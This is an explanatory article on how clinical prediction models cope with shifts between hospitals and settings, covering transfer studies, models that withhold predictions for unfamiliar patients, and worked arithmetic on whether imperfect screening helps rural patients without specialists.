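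Butler and colleagues recommend drawing a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and marking the variables that a change of setting would alter. In their example, smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and lung cancer causes weight loss. If a screening programme finds cancers earlier, patients will have lost less weight at diagnosis, so a model that relies on weight loss will miss more of them. A developer who expects screening to differ between sites might therefore leave weight loss out, but the model would then lose useful information at hospitals where screening has not changed. If the graph is wrong, the developer may also leave out the wrong variables.

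Modelling an unstable input is sometimes better than discarding it. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on patients admitted to intensive care in Boston on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions, when doctors order tests in a different pattern. A network trained to predict which tests would come next and when, as well as the risk of death, transferred better than models that ignored the pattern. The change from weekdays to weekends at one hospital is mild, though, compared with a move to a rural hospital whose laboratory closes at night.

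### Simpler models transferred better

Simpler models lost less accuracy than complex ones when moved between Dresden and Boston, in either direction. Bohlen and colleagues compared six kinds of model on three tasks, using 28 routine measurements. When predicting deaths, logistic regression lost just over 0.06 in AUROC, while a neural network lost 0.10 to 0.12. The most accurate model in the new city was an explainable boosting machine, which lets each input have a curved effect but mostly keeps the inputs' effects separate. In the city where it was trained, it was within 0.01 of the most accurate complex model.

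The researchers could also see why some inputs failed. Dresden appears to have recorded room air as 21% oxygen for patients who were not on a ventilator, so low oxygen settings there indicated healthier patients, whereas in Boston they were associated with a higher risk of death. But simple and complex models had learned much the same effects for such inputs, so these effects don't explain why the complex models lost more performance. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that the complex models had also learned subtler local patterns.

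Two hospitals are too few to establish a rule, and the study measured ranking but not calibration. In the study of drift at Veterans Affairs hospitals, a neural network and a random forest kept their calibration better than regression did. Large models trained on many hospitals may behave differently from a small network trained on one. Still, a simple local model is a sensible baseline for a hospital with a few hundred or a few thousand patients, and any complex imported model should have to outperform it.

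### Letting the model refuse

If a model fits most patients but not all, it can pass the rest to a clinician. It might withhold a prediction when the predicted risk is close to the alert threshold, or when a conformal prediction set contains both "sepsis" and "no sepsis". For models that do badly on unfamiliar patients, Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest withholding predictions when a patient differs too much from the training data.

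A shift can break the conformal guarantee, but a hospital can restore it by choosing the cut-off on its own recent patients. With 100 recent patients and a target of 90%, the prediction sets will probably contain the right answer for 84% to 95% of future patients, as long as nothing changes again. The hospital should check this separately for patients with sepsis, because if only 3% of patients have it, a system that always answers "no sepsis" is right 97% of the time even though it misses every case.

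Refusal works only if somebody can take the case. In a city hospital, a specialist may look at the scan an hour later, but patients at the Thai eye clinics had to go to another clinic on another day. The thyroid ensemble referred most of the outside images to a radiologist. Those referrals would not help a clinic that bought such a system because it had no radiologist.

Refusals are also likely to fall mostly on under-represented patients, since a familiarity check is meant to flag them. Suppose a system refuses 10% of patients whose type was common in its training data and 40% of those whose type was rare. If the rare group makes up 10% of patients at a city hospital and 60% at a rural clinic, the system will refuse 13% of patients at the hospital and 28% at the clinic. The Indian eye-screening system showed such a pattern by age, but none of these studies compares refusal rates for urban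 and rural patients, so the size of any rural gap is unknown.

A refusal may still be better for these patients than a confident mistake. The unfairness comes from what happens after the refusal, so a hospital should record how long refused patients wait and whether they are ever seen. It should also include them when it evaluates the system, because a model can look very accurate if it answers only the easy cases.

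### An imperfect model or no specialist

Declining to use a model is the right choice when it ranks patients barely better than chance, or when the hospital cannot find out whether it works. The main argument against declining is that the model should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, and in some places nobody would examine them at all.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 villagers have an eye disease that needs a specialist. If a system catches 63% of them, and 30% of the people it flags have the disease, roughly as in the house-to-house screening in India, it finds 63 people and sends about 150 others on an unnecessary journey. This would be a poor result for a city eye clinic, but without the system perhaps none of the 100 would be found.

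The reply is that it is seldom zero, and that a wrong all-clear can do harm. Suppose 30 of the 100 would have gone to a doctor in time because their sight was getting worse. Of the 63 people the system finds, about 19 would have gone anyway, so it helps 44. Of the 37 it misses, about 11 would have gone but might now stay at home because a machine told them their eyes were fine. The net gain is 33 people, about half of what the detection rate suggests. If everyone with an all-clear stays at home, the calculation reduces to:

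net gain = share the system finds − share who would have got care anyway

The system does good on this measure only if it finds more people than the existing route does, and the unnecessary journeys still count against it. The argument for an imperfect model is therefore strong in a village that no eye doctor visits, but much weaker for the farmer with a fever, who is already in a hospital with a nurse. If the nurse would recognise 85% of sepsis cases and the model detects 80%, a ward that relies on the model alone will miss more cases than before.

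The ward could instead give extra care when the model raises an alert, without withdrawing any usual care when the score is low. The nurse overlooks 15 of every 100 cases, and the model would catch 12 of those if its misses were unrelated to the nurse's. This approach would produce more false alarms and save no staff time, though saving time may be why the hospital wanted the model.

A village without a specialist also has nobody to notice the system's mistakes. The screening programme could send a random sample of the people it clears, or just their pictures, to a distant specialist. In the example above, about 5% of cleared people have the disease, so a sample of 100 would contain around five missed cases, enough to show that an all-clear is not safe to rely on.
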